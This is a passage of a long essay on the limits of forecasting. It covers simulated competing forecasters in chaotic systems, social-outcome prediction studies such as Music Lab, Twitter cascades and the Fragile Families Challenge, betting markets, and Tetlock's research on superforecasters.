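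Hübler and Pines also found that a program can sometimes predict better if it adds noise or steers the system along a chaotic path. This is partly because of how their program fills the gaps between observations. If it holds y at one value, it collects observations only there and draws straight lines from them to the edges of the range. These lines meet in a sharp corner that distorts the model. A chaotic path covers the whole range and removes the corner. They point out that a better way of filling the gaps would weaken this effect. But observing the whole range has a more general advantage, because it gives the program a usable model when conditions suddenly change.

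### Two forecasters in one system

In the two-agent version, both programs observe the same y and their pushes add up. At every step, each program may try a change, such as switching its control on or off or choosing another goal. The probability that it does so is its current prediction error multiplied by a small constant, c. After a trial period, it undoes the change if its error has risen. A program with a large error therefore experiments often, but even a very accurate one still experiments occasionally, so no arrangement is permanent.

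While both programs are passive, each has the same forecast error as it would alone. In a chaotic system, this error is large for forecasts several steps ahead, and one of the programs soon switches on its control.

The active program then becomes the leader and the passive one the follower. The leader's error is the same as a single controlling program's. The follower often predicts better than before without doing anything, because the leader has made the system more regular. How much better depends on the leader's goal. In Hübler and Pines's formula, each further step multiplies the follower's error by exp(2λ) and adds the one-step error again, where λ is now the Lyapunov exponent of the leader's path. At the border between order and chaos, λ is zero, so an error of 1 at one step grows to only 5 at five steps. If the leader's path is as chaotic as the free system at p = 4, the error grows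 to 341.

When both programs pushed at once, y usually followed one of the two paths, generally the more complicated one. In one run, a program with a chaotic goal controlled the system while its rival aimed for a repeating cycle. At step 1,300 the first program switched to a constant goal, and about 100 steps later y was following the rival's cycle. To explain the advantage of complicated goals, Hübler and Pines give the example that a push repeating every two steps cannot cancel one that repeats every four, but a program aiming for an eight-step cycle can allow for its rival's four-step pattern.

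The winner of such a contest has the same error as a single program in control. The loser's error is mainly the squared distance between the two paths, again divided by σ². If the paths typically differ by 0.1, that term is about 278. The loser can usually reduce its error greatly by switching off its control and becoming a follower.

Competition produced chaos when both programs pursued chaotic goals. In one run, both set their goal to p = 3.8 but followed different paths, because chaotic sequences with the same setting soon separate. The variable y followed neither path for most of the run, and followed them only when they happened to come close together.

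Over longer runs, trial and error led each program to choose a more complicated goal than its rival's, because doing so let it take control. This drove both goals towards chaos. But once the leader's path became chaotic, the follower's error rose sharply, so the follower experimented more often and soon challenged the leader. The goals therefore moved from various starting values towards p ≈ 3.56, just below the onset of chaos, where the leader-follower arrangement lasted longest.

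The rule for experimenting gives an idea of how much longer. A program waits an average of 1/(c × error) steps before it tries something new. Hübler and Pines set c to 0.0002 for switching control on or off. If the programs judge themselves by their five-step forecasts, a follower with an error of 5 waits about 1,000 steps, and one with an error of 341 waits about 15. Their formulas for these lifetimes put c in the numerator, which contradicts the rule and would give lifetimes of less than one step. This is probably a slip, and it doesn't change which arrangement lasts longest.

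The programs never communicate, so the leader-follower pattern depends on each program being able to detect a rival. A program switches on its control and checks whether it can steer y along a simple path. If it can't, another program is probably already pushing y, and the first becomes passive again. According to Hübler and Pines, typical learning strategies led to chaos, and the ability to recognise another agent was enough to produce the cooperative pattern.

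A second forecaster can thus make the system more predictable for both than the free chaotic system is, or less predictable for at least one of them. The improvement comes entirely from the leader's control of the system. A follower that only observes doesn't affect anyone else's forecasts.

### What depends on the model's assumptions

The two programs were equally capable, each with a memory of 100 observations and a complexity of 10, so these runs can't show how far a more capable forecaster would out-predict a weaker one. Hübler and Pines planned to study rivals of very different ability. Their preliminary results suggested that a poorly chosen memory or complexity may also make a program lose the contest for control. They kept p at 4 in the two-agent runs for which they list its value, so they did not test rivalry in a system that was itself changing.

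Hübler and Pines described the simulations as "work in progress" in the abstract of their working paper, but they also suggested that the success of more complicated strategies in the model might help to explain why Serb forces were outmanoeuvring the United Nations in the war in Bosnia. The model is weak support for a claim about a war. It has one variable and no hidden information, and pushing the system uses no resources, whereas in a war each side conceals its intentions and every move uses resources.

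The drift towards the "edge of chaos", the border between regular and chaotic behaviour, has received the most follow-up. In *Imitation Games*, Kaneko and Suzuki simulated artificial birds that sing sequences generated by a form of the same chaotic rule. The bird that better imitates its opponent's song wins, and winners have more offspring, with small random changes to their songs. The population evolved to the border between chaos and a periodic window, at a setting equivalent to p ≈ 3.96, well inside the mostly chaotic range and far from the 3.56 that Hübler and Pines found. When Kaneko and Suzuki compared songs only by whether each note was above or below zero, the population on a grid kept switching between settings.

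Hübler's group later obtained a similar result without forecasters. In *Adaptation to the Edge of Chaos in the Self-adjusting Logistic Map*, Melby, Kaidel and colleagues let slow fluctuations in y adjust the setting that governs y. The setting wandered at random while y was chaotic, but stopped as soon as it reached a periodic window, because regular cycles contain no slow fluctuations. They started 300 runs at settings spread evenly from 3.4 to 4, and after 60,000 steps very few were still in the chaotic range. They also report that Pierre and Hübler (1994) again found two competing forecasters moving the system to the edge of chaos.

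A system can therefore reach the edge of chaos without competition or prediction, and where that edge lies depends on the model's rules. *Dynamics of Oscillators Coupled by a Medium with Adaptive Impact* (2012) notes that other researchers disputed some of Norman Packard's early results, which had shown evolving computer programs moving toward the same edge. Two simulated forecasters settling there gives us little reason to expect that markets or governments will.

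The finding that interacting learners can create chaos has held up better, though they don't always create it. In *Coupled Replicator Equations*, two programs with perfect memory can behave chaotically as they learn to play rock-paper-scissors against each other. Bischi and Kopel (2001), in *Equilibrium selection in a nonlinear duopoly game with adaptive expectations*, modelled two competing firms that gradually revise their expectations of each other's output, and found several stable outcomes in the same market. To predict such a market, a forecaster needs to know which outcome the market's starting conditions lead to.

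In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) extended the problem to any number of forecasters and found a threshold between stability and chaos. In their model, several programs predict the same outcome, and each prediction pushes the outcome away from itself. Hedge funds could have this effect if their trades removed the price differences they predicted. Each program has an influence, comparable to a fund's capital, and a learning rate, which sets how strongly it corrects its model after each round. If the learning rates are low enough, the programs generally settle on the best available predictions. But at any fixed learning rate that they all share, their predictions become chaotic once their total influence is large enough.

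Their simulated example shows how influence and learning rate combine. The programs divide their weight between two features of the data, and the stable solution puts 70% on one of them. This solution holds only if

20 × learning rate × (1 + total influence) < 9.5

With a learning rate of 0.05, the limit on total influence is about 8.5. Piliouras and Yu ran the model with an influence of 14, and both the predictions and their errors fluctuated chaotically. The same happened when the programs learned from noisy samples. Halving the learning rate would raise the limit to about 18 and make the solution stable again.

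In the later model, the threshold depends on the forecasters' total influence, not on their number. A single forecaster can make the system chaotic and destabilise its own predictions if it has enough influence and corrects itself too strongly, whereas Hübler and Pines had attributed the instability to the arrival of a rival. Many forecasters can remain stable together if each has little influence or learns slowly.

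## How predictable social outcomes have proved to be

Hübler and Pines could tell how much of their programs' error came from chance because they had written the rules of the system. Nobody knows the rules of a society, so a poor social forecast may be due to chance or a bad method. To distinguish the two, researchers have run the same social process several times, given many teams the same data, or simulated a process under rules they chose.

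Most of these studies measure success by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always predicting the average)

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. For yes-or-no outcomes, it is the same as the skill score. Because R² squares the errors, it can make forecasts look better than they seem in practice. For example, an R² of 0.2 means that the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from always predicting the average.

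### The same songs in eight worlds

In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment known as Music Lab. They put 48 songs by unknown bands on a website, where 14,341 visitors could listen to, rate and download them. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly sent the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs, no downloads and a similar mix of people. Differences between the worlds therefore came from chance and from visitors copying one another.

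The researchers measured each song's appeal by the choices of visitors who saw no download counts. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th in appeal but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five most appealing had only about a 50% chance of finishing in a world's top five. When the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads, which made the leaders more visible, the hits became bigger and harder to predict.

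Parallel worlds can give a ceiling for any forecaster who has to predict before the first visitor arrives. Suppose that a song's success in one world is

success = m + e

where m is its average success over all the worlds that might have developed, and e is the effect of chance in this one. The best forecast is m. Because chance works independently in each world, the correlation between the songs' success in two worlds is

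variance of m / (variance of m + variance of e)

This correlation is also the R² a forecaster would get by knowing every m exactly. If it were 0.6, greater intelligence could not raise the share of variation explained in advance above 60%. A forecaster could do better by also knowing which visitors would enter which world, and in what order, or by waiting for the first hundred downloads.

*Predictive Analysis for Social Processes I* (Colbaugh and Glass, 2009) describes how copying can make an option's popularity differ from its appeal. In its simplest model, each person chooses an option once the share of others who have chosen it reaches that person's threshold. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave a well-known example in 1978. In a crowd of 100, one person will riot whatever the others do, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on, until everyone is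 rioting. But if the person who needed one companion needs two instead, the riot stops at one person.

These two crowds would look almost identical in a survey of attitudes, but a forecaster who knew every threshold would predict both correctly. Colbaugh and Glass conclude that a useful forecast has to model how people influence one another, because data on the appeal of each option are not enough.

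### How far a perfect model of Twitter could go

Martin, Watts and colleagues studied Twitter, a larger system where copying matters. They tried to predict how often users would pass on each of 852 million posts from February 2015 that contained links. They fitted their models to the first three weeks and tested them on the last week. The content of a post explained less than 5% of the variation. Basic facts about the user, such as follower count, explained almost 20%. Adding the average success of the user's earlier posts raised the figure to 42%, or 48% for posts with complete data.

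A user's average past success predicted nearly as well alone as it did combined with all the other information. Martin and colleagues took this as a sign that much of the remaining variation was chance. The inference is weaker than it looks, because the other information may have repeated what past success already reflected. Different data, such as private messages between users, might have improved the predictions more.

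They therefore also built an artificial network of 7 million accounts in which they controlled everything. Each account that received a post passed it to each of its neighbours with a fixed probability. A post's infectiousness was the average number of accounts that each recipient passed it to. The researchers ran 8 billion simulations, including 1,000 repeats for every combination of starting user and infectiousness. Differences among those repeats were due only to chance, so the simulations showed how well a perfect forecaster could do.

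When all posts were equally infectious, at levels that fitted Twitter, the perfect forecaster's R² was 0.93. When infectiousness varied by 15% from post to post, R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew every post's infectiousness exactly. The variation produced more highly infectious posts, which occasionally reach enormous audiences, and which ones do is largely a matter of chance. This outweighed the usual effect of variation in a known factor, which is to make outcomes easier to explain. Errors in estimating infectiousness also lowered R², which in one set of simulations fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the typical error increased from 20% to 30%.

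The simulation's ceiling of 0.60 may not apply to Twitter, because people decide what to share in more complicated ways than the simulated accounts, and nobody has measured how much the infectiousness of real posts varies. If 0.60 were the true ceiling, the best real model, at 0.48, would already have reached four fifths of it. The ceiling also depends on how forecasts are scored. R² squares the errors, so a few huge cascades can dominate it. A forecaster asked only which posts would do better than average might come much closer to a perfect score.

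Martin and colleagues excluded forecasts made after a post had begun to spread. They wanted to know whether anyone could tell in advance what makes a post succeed, and early popularity does little to explain that. Traders and health officials, however, can usually use early signs in their forecasts. A forecaster who notices these signs faster than others can gain an advantage even in a system where nobody could have picked the winners beforehand.

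### 160 teams and four variables

A child's school grades depend less on people copying each other than a song's success does, and researchers can collect much more detailed data to predict them. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict such outcomes from the same data. The data came from a study of 4,242 families with a child born in a large US city around 2000. By the time the children were nine, interviewers had questioned them, their parents and their teachers, visited their homes and given them tests, producing 12,942 variables for each family.

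The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. They saw the outcomes for half of the families and used them to build their models. The organisers withheld the rest and scored the final predictions on families whose outcomes no team had seen. This was easier than a true forecast, because the teams could learn from other children who had already reached 15.

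The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for each of the other outcomes. The organisers compared these results with a simple statistical model that used only four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born, and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was nine. The best entries, many of which used complex machine learning and thousands of variables, were only somewhat better than this model, and many entries were worse.

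The teams used varied methods but made very similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. Combining the entries therefore barely improved accuracy, since averaging removes errors only when forecasters make different errors.

The teams also did badly on the same families. Much of this pattern would appear even if everyone were equally predictable, though *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review of research on the subject, takes it as evidence that some people are intrinsically hard to predict. Suppose each family has a 6% chance of eviction and every team correctly predicts 6%. The squared error is 0.88 for each family that is evicted and 0.004 for each of the others. The evicted families look harder to predict only because the rare event happened to them. Salganik and colleagues report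 that errors were large for families that experienced such events and small for the rest.

A forecast of a rare event can also be useful even if its R² is low. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that the yes-or-no outcomes had very different frequencies, from 6% for eviction to 23% for job training, which makes their R² values hard to compare. A forecaster might be able to identify a tenth of families whose chance of eviction is 22%, while the chance for everyone else is 4.2%. Knowing which families are five times as likely to lose their homes would matter a great deal to a housing charity, but the forecaster's R² would be 0.05, the same as the best entries achieved.

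### What the families explained

Sara McLanahan, who helped to run both the original study and the challenge, told Princeton SPIA (2020), the university's school of public affairs, that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories leave out important variables. The interviews with 40 of the families, including the one that explained Charles's bad term in the basement, were meant to help decide between these explanations. For that study, published as *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) chose mainly children whose grades had been much higher or lower than the best entry predicted, along with some whose grades it had predicted well. The person who led each interview didn't know the child's grades, to avoid steering the family towards an explanation.

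Some of the causes arose after the last data were collected, at age nine. One girl, called Bella in the study, had a stable early childhood, but then her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella's grades fell, and she eventually dropped out of high school.

In other cases the cause existed earlier, but no survey had asked about it. When Lola was young, her mother was involved in illegal activities, and an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning. Her grandparents gave her an address in a better school district and later a home. The best entry predicted a grade average of 3.04 out of 4, and she reported 3.75. Sometimes a survey had asked, but the available answers were too crude. Hennessey, who was predicted to average 2.71 and reported 1.25, had said at nine that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest answer available, and it covered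 both ordinary distance and fights in which her mother threw her out of the house or called the police.

Lundberg and colleagues count all of these as sources of irreducible error, because no better method could remove them from this dataset. Only some of them qualify if irreducible error is defined relative to all the information obtainable at the time. Another interviewer could have asked about Lola's neighbour, for example. But when Bella turned nine, nobody could have recorded her father's later death, although in other families a parent's medical history might have given some warning.

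The remaining error is learning error, which comes from having too few cases to learn how the variables relate to the outcome. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no answers, the number of possible combinations would far exceed the number of people who have ever lived. If an expert cut the variables to the 1,000 most relevant and allowed only for separate and pairwise effects, the model would still have 500,500 parameters to estimate, but the teams had grades for only 2,121 children.

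Asking each family more questions would capture people like Lola's neighbour, but unless the study also added many more families, the extra combinations of answers could make the predictions worse. The interviews did not reveal a short list of missing questions that would have helped with most children. One boy had a wealthy mentor from another state, and another had a landlord who built him a gym in the basement. A model can learn little from something that happens to one child in a thousand.

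Lundberg and colleagues didn't measure how much of the total error came from each source. Families can also find a reason for almost any outcome in hindsight. If Bella had done well at school, her family might have said that her father's death made her work harder. The interviews show convincingly how such errors can arise but are weaker evidence that these particular events caused them.

### Richer records and newer models

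The teams submitted their entries in 2017, before researchers could use large language models and often without access to government records. In 2023, Germans Savcisens and colleagues published life2vec, a model built on such records from Denmark. It treats a life as a sequence of events, such as a diagnosis, a new job or a move, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. They trained it on the records of millions of Danes and used it to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within the next four years.

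On a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction, life2vec scored 0.41, about a tenth better than the next-best method. The score is a form of correlation, so its square, about 0.17, is roughly equivalent to R². Millions of cases and much better methods improved prediction but left most of the variation unexplained. Predicting death was also easier than predicting Bella's grades in one important way, because some people who die within four years already have a serious diagnosis, whereas the last data on Bella came six years before her grades.

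Predicting how long a person will live from a few social facts is much harder. The best model in *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, which combined several algorithms, reached an R² of only 0.013. Most of its predictions fell between the ages of 76 and 82, so it could hardly distinguish people who died young from those who lived to 95. Insurers can still use such data to price policies for large groups, because they need only the average lifespan.

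Text may contain some of what surveys miss. In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, researchers used language models to predict cognitive ability and education from essays by British children born in 1958. The paper's full title describes the predictions as "close to or better than genomics or expert assessment". Predicting education is closer to a real forecast than inferring ability, because a child's spelling and vocabulary show fairly directly how able the child is at the time of writing. These pupils went through a school system that no longer exists, and the researchers warn that the result may not apply to children today.

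In 2024, Dutch researchers opened PreFer, a challenge to predict, from information up to 2020, who would have a child in the following three years. Some teams use a survey of a few thousand people that covers many topics, including their plans to have children. Others use government registers, which cover the whole population in less personal detail. Comparing their results can show whether data on more people or answers to more questions improve prediction more, which the Fragile Families data could not show.

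### Football markets and the meaning of 3%

Sport offers something that life histories don't: thousands of similar events for which many people have tried to find the best forecast and bet money on it. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, used more than 7,000 American football games to compare betting markets with much simpler methods. One model always gave the home team a 58% chance of winning, its historical frequency. Another also used each team's results in its last 16 games:

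chance of a home win = 0.58 + (home team's share of wins − visitors' share of wins)/2

They also averaged predictions from a contest in which fans competed for cash prizes. The table shows each method's typical error in predicting the final difference in score. The last column gives R², calculated from those errors, relative to the model based only on which team is at home.

| Method | Typical error (points) | R² |
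|---|---|---|
| Home advantage only | 14.5 | 0 |
| Home advantage and recent results | 13.7 | 0.11 |
| Average of fans' predictions | 13.4 | 0.15 |
| Betting markets | 13.3 | 0.16 |

The markets' typical error was 3% smaller than that of the model that used recent results. Goel and colleagues concluded that information brings steeply diminishing returns and that there may be severe limits to prediction. They also found no simple pattern that the markets had missed. Correcting the markets' forecasts for which teams were playing did not reduce the error.

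Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that this 3% gain was still half as large as the gain from knowing how good the teams were. (Both gains are in game points, though he labels them percentage points.) Measured by R², the markets explained almost 1.5 times as much of the variation as the model did, but most of it remained unexplained. He adds that leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep games uncertain, so a small gain there is little evidence about other kinds of question.

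Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They repeated the comparison for games in which one team had won at least 9 of its last 16 and the other had lost at least 9. The error from using home advantage alone rose to 15.1 points, compared with 13.5 for the model that included recent results and 13.2 and 13.0 for the two betting markets. Knowing the teams' recent results reduced the error by 1.6 points, and the markets reduced it by only another 0.3 to 0.5. That further gain is a third or less of the first, which counts against Alexander's comparison.

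But leagues try to keep games close, and the test does little to avoid that effect. A game between a team with nine wins and one with seven counts as a mismatch, yet if the weaker team is at home, the simple model gives it a 52% chance of winning. Political questions can be far more one-sided, so Alexander is probably right that football sets no limit for them. This does not show, however, that better forecasters would gain more on the political questions that are uncertain.

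Films vary much more than football teams. The study compared a play-money market with a model that predicted opening-weekend revenue for about 100 films. According to Astral Codex Ten, the market's error was 6% smaller, on a logarithmic scale that measures errors as ratios. The model used the number of screens showing the film and the number of people searching for it online. Alexander points out that these already separate a small independent film from a Disney blockbuster. The number of screens is also partly a forecast, because cinemas give more screens to films they expect to sell. The "simple" model therefore included the industry's judgement, so the 6% understates what human expertise contributed.

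Trading has since grown enormously. Alexander asked an AI program to repeat the sports study with recent bets from Polymarket and Kalshi. It reported almost the same result, but he could not follow its reasoning and does not vouch for the result. If the result is right, more money and more traders have barely improved sports forecasts in 16 years. This could be because the markets are already close to the limit of how accurately sport can be predicted, or because traders all use the same public statistics and have stopped finding new ones.

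The same ambiguity affects the Fragile Families results. The failure of 160 teams makes it unlikely that a cleverer team could do much better with the same survey, but it is little evidence of how well a forecaster could do by also talking to the neighbours. Music Lab comes closer to showing a limit on every forecaster, because it measures chance directly. But that limit applies only to forecasts made before the first download, and few outcomes allow such an experiment. An election, for example, cannot be held in eight parallel countries. For wars, elections and economic policy, the practical way to find out whether the best forecasts can be improved is to have people compete on the same questions and see whether some of them keep winning.

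## What makes some human forecasters better than others

The American psychologist Philip Tetlock ran competitions of this kind between 1984 and 2003, collecting roughly 28,000 forecasts from 284 officials, professors, journalists and other experts. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. In 1988, for example, he asked whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev. Most questions concerned events one, three or five years ahead. The experts made forecasts inside and outside their fields, so Tetlock could compare specialists with well-read outsiders. He also compared both groups with simple rules, such as assuming that an event would happen as often as it had in the past.

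Specialists struggled to beat the outsiders, or to beat forecasts based on past frequencies when predicting changes of leader, policy and economic conditions. They were less accurate the further ahead they forecast, and did worst against the simple rules on forecasts three to five years ahead. How people thought mattered more than what they specialised in. Tetlock's "hedgehogs", who explained events by one big theory, were more overconfident than his "foxes", who combined many smaller ideas.

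Journalists often summarised Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* as showing that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject that reading in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024). They add that accuracy fell at different rates for different regions, periods and subjects, and that the book had no data on forecasts beyond five years. The book also offers little evidence about intelligence, because nearly all the forecasters in it were highly educated. It mainly shows that specialists forecast little better than attentive readers of the news.

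### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a four-year forecasting tournament between five university groups. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped lead one of them, the Good Judgment Project, which beat the others two years in a row. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes how the project worked. It recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. All had a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of tests. They earned $150 for the first year and $250 for the second regardless of accuracy, but public rankings gave them a reason to do well.

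The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams of about 15. They also trained some forecasters to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for wishful thinking. After each year, they moved the top 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into elite teams.

IARPA chose the questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device within a given three-month period. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and forecasters could revise their answers at any time. The project averaged each person's Brier score over the days a question was open. Its scores ran from 0 to 2, so they are halved here. The 743 regular forecasters who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions averaged 0.15, while giving every outcome the same probability would have scored about 0.27. The best superforecasters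 came close to 0.066. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains that this is the score for being 93% confident and right 93% of the time.

Luck cannot explain these differences. After 25 questions had closed, Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. Over the remaining 174 questions, the best group stayed ahead by about half a standard deviation. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), also by Mellers's group, reports that superforecasters did not slip back towards the average in either of the two years after they were selected. This is surprising, because anyone chosen for top scores has probably had some luck. But the superforecasters had also joined elite teams, and working with better colleagues may have hidden a decline.

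The same study found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, Hindustan Times reports. If errors on these questions doubled every month, then by the horizon law superforecasters would have needed to start with errors 256 times smaller to gain those 240 days. They can hardly have been that much better informed, so political questions of this kind probably become unpredictable much more slowly than a chaotic system does.

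### How much of the skill is intelligence

The table shows how strongly each trait or condition correlated with accuracy among the 743 regular forecasters. Positive numbers mean better forecasts.

| Trait or condition | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (a test of visual patterns) | 0.23 |
| Intelligence (several tests combined) | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Open-mindedness | 0.10 |
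| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent on each question | 0.30 |
| Number of forecasts made per question | 0.49 |

A correlation of 0.22 means that intelligence accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. A forecaster more intelligent than 84% of the group should be more accurate than about 59% of it. Assuming half of the forecasters worked in teams, joining one improved accuracy by about as much as 2.7 standard deviations of intelligence. The researchers assigned people to teams at random, so the teams must have caused this gain. The correlation with intelligence may partly reflect that bright people enjoy the task and read more.

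Accuracy correlated most strongly with how often people revised their forecasts. Someone who revises whenever news arrives will score better over the life of a question even if her first forecast was ordinary. When Mellers and colleagues scored only first forecasts, frequent revisers had no advantage, while the other correlations stayed strong. Revising also accounts for about a third of the link between intelligence and accuracy, because more intelligent forecasters revised more often.

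Intelligence mattered less as the tournament went on. The correlation between pattern-test scores and accuracy fell from 0.22 for the first 50 questions to 0.10 for the last 50. Practice may have helped forecasters with lower scores catch up, or the later questions may have depended less on reasoning. Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together explained about 10% of the variation in accuracy. Adding training, teams, time and revision raised this to 41%.

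### Bias, information and noise

Correlations show who forecasts well but not what they do differently. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) used the project's data to separate three ways forecasters can improve. The paper illustrates these with an example in which someone tosses a fair coin twice while others forecast the chance of two heads.

Without further information, the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads is 25%. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss will say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. This variation is information because it tracks the truth. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, and this consistent error is bias. A forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one will also say 50% or 0%. Those answers are right on average, but their variation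 is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

For real events, the model adds up all the relevant signals, including those that do not exist yet, into a hidden quantity, Z*. The event happens if Z* is above zero. The forecaster's own reading of the signals is Z, and

bias = average of Z − average of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − information

Z* has a variance of 1, so information runs from 0 (complete ignorance) to 1 (omniscience). The model assumes forecasters don't know how noisy their readings are, so they trust them too much and state probabilities that are too extreme. The model therefore counts overconfidence as noise, not bias.

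Satopää and colleagues applied this to forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. The table shows how much each kind of improvement lowered the Brier score, as a percentage of the comparison group's score.

| Comparison | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and untrained individuals | 6.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Trained teams and trained individuals | 8.1 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
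| Superforecasters and trained teams | 16.9 | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| Superforecasters and untrained individuals | 23.5 | 15.0 | 8.1 |

In each of the last two comparisons, about half of the superforecasters' advantage came from lower noise and under a fifth from more information. The training was meant to correct biases but worked almost entirely by making people more consistent. Satopää and colleagues suggest that superforecasters may rely more on discipline than on creativity.

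Averaging several people's forecasts can provide much of that consistency, even if none of them is exceptional. The model's estimate of noise is 1.02 for untrained individuals and 0.28 for superforecasters. If people's noise were independent, averaging the readings of four untrained forecasters would reduce it to about 0.26. In practice it would take more than four, because forecasters share some of their errors. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averages work almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex ways of combining forecasts also reduce bias and extract more information.

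Superforecasters knew substantially more than untrained individuals, with estimated information of 0.60 compared with 0.32. This extra information makes only a small contribution in the table, partly because noise reduces its benefit. With these estimates, the model's formula for the expected Brier score implies that the extra information would improve an untrained forecaster's score by about 0.016, but by about 0.025 if she already had a superforecaster's low noise and bias.

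The same formula gives superforecasters an expected score of 0.13, and removing all their remaining noise and bias would lower it only to about 0.10. This suggests that roughly three quarters of their remaining error comes from information they lack, including facts nobody could have known at the time. These figures are rough because the model overstates both groups' errors. It implies scores of about 0.25 for untrained individuals and 0.13 for superforecasters, but the actual scores were 0.19 and 0.08.

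The split also doesn't measure how much intelligence matters, because consistency may itself require intelligence, for example to notice that two questions are alike and should have similar answers.

### Forecasts over decades

Evidence on longer forecasts is scarce. Many old predictions were too vague to check, or the figures needed to check them are no longer available, according to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. A 1980 forecast of the world's population in 2000, 6.35 billion, was only about 3% too high, but population is one of the easiest social quantities to predict.

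Tetlock and colleagues looked for political questions that were neither impossible to predict nor trivial. Tetlock had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to estimate the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also forecast changes to 40 borders or territories over the same periods. By 2022 the researchers could score all the forecasts.

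On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was 56% smaller than the error from always forecasting the overall frequency, while the non-specialists' was 25% smaller. The specialists' advantage did not come simply from predicting proliferation more often. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. On borders, specialists had no advantage. Their error was 24% below the same baseline, compared with 28% for non-specialists, and errors grew about 2.5 times faster with time than on nuclear weapons. One possible reason is that a bomb programme takes years and needs reactors or enrichment plants that specialists can follow, while a border can change after one political crisis.

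This evidence for the specialists' advantage is encouraging but thin. It depends heavily on three countries, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. The statistical tests also treat the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts for a country as separate cases, although a country that goes nuclear within ten years has also done so within 25. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an 11% chance of nuclear war within 25 years, while the others gave 18%. The specialists scored better because there was no war, and a single war would have reversed that result.

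These people were experts, not superforecasters, who usually forecast months ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, has since compared the two groups in a 2022 tournament and found neither clearly more accurate on questions settled by 2025. Both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. These results cover only three years, far short of the decades for which governments want forecasts.

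### From people to machines

Selection probably lowered the correlation of 0.22, so it is weak evidence that a far more intelligent machine would forecast only slightly better. The volunteers averaged 8.56 out of 12 on the pattern test, compared with 7.07 for first-year students at the University of Toronto, and did about as well as MIT students on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers. Similarly, height predicts little about who scores most among professional basketball players, because few short people become professionals.

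Both measures were also imperfect. Correcting for the measured reliability of the pattern test and the accuracy scores raises the correlation from 0.23 to 0.29. If intelligence varies 1.5 times as much in the general population as it did among the volunteers, the correlation there would be about 0.41. Intelligence would then explain about 17% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 5% at a correlation of 0.23.

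Even a perfect measure of how intelligence relates to forecasting accuracy across the whole population would be of little use for predicting the accuracy of a machine far outside the human range. Extending the human trend in a straight line would eventually predict better scores than the randomness of events allows, so the gains must flatten somewhere, and data on people cannot show where. Mellers and colleagues also could not have measured the value of abilities that no volunteer had, such as reading every available document on a question.

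Reducing noise is probably the easiest of the three improvements for a machine, since it can answer the same question many times and average the results. If AI forecasters now match superforecasters, as an analysis cited by Hindustan Times suggests, lower noise may account for much of that progress. To do much better than superforecasters, they would need to find information that superforecasters miss.

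## How AI forecasters compare with people and markets

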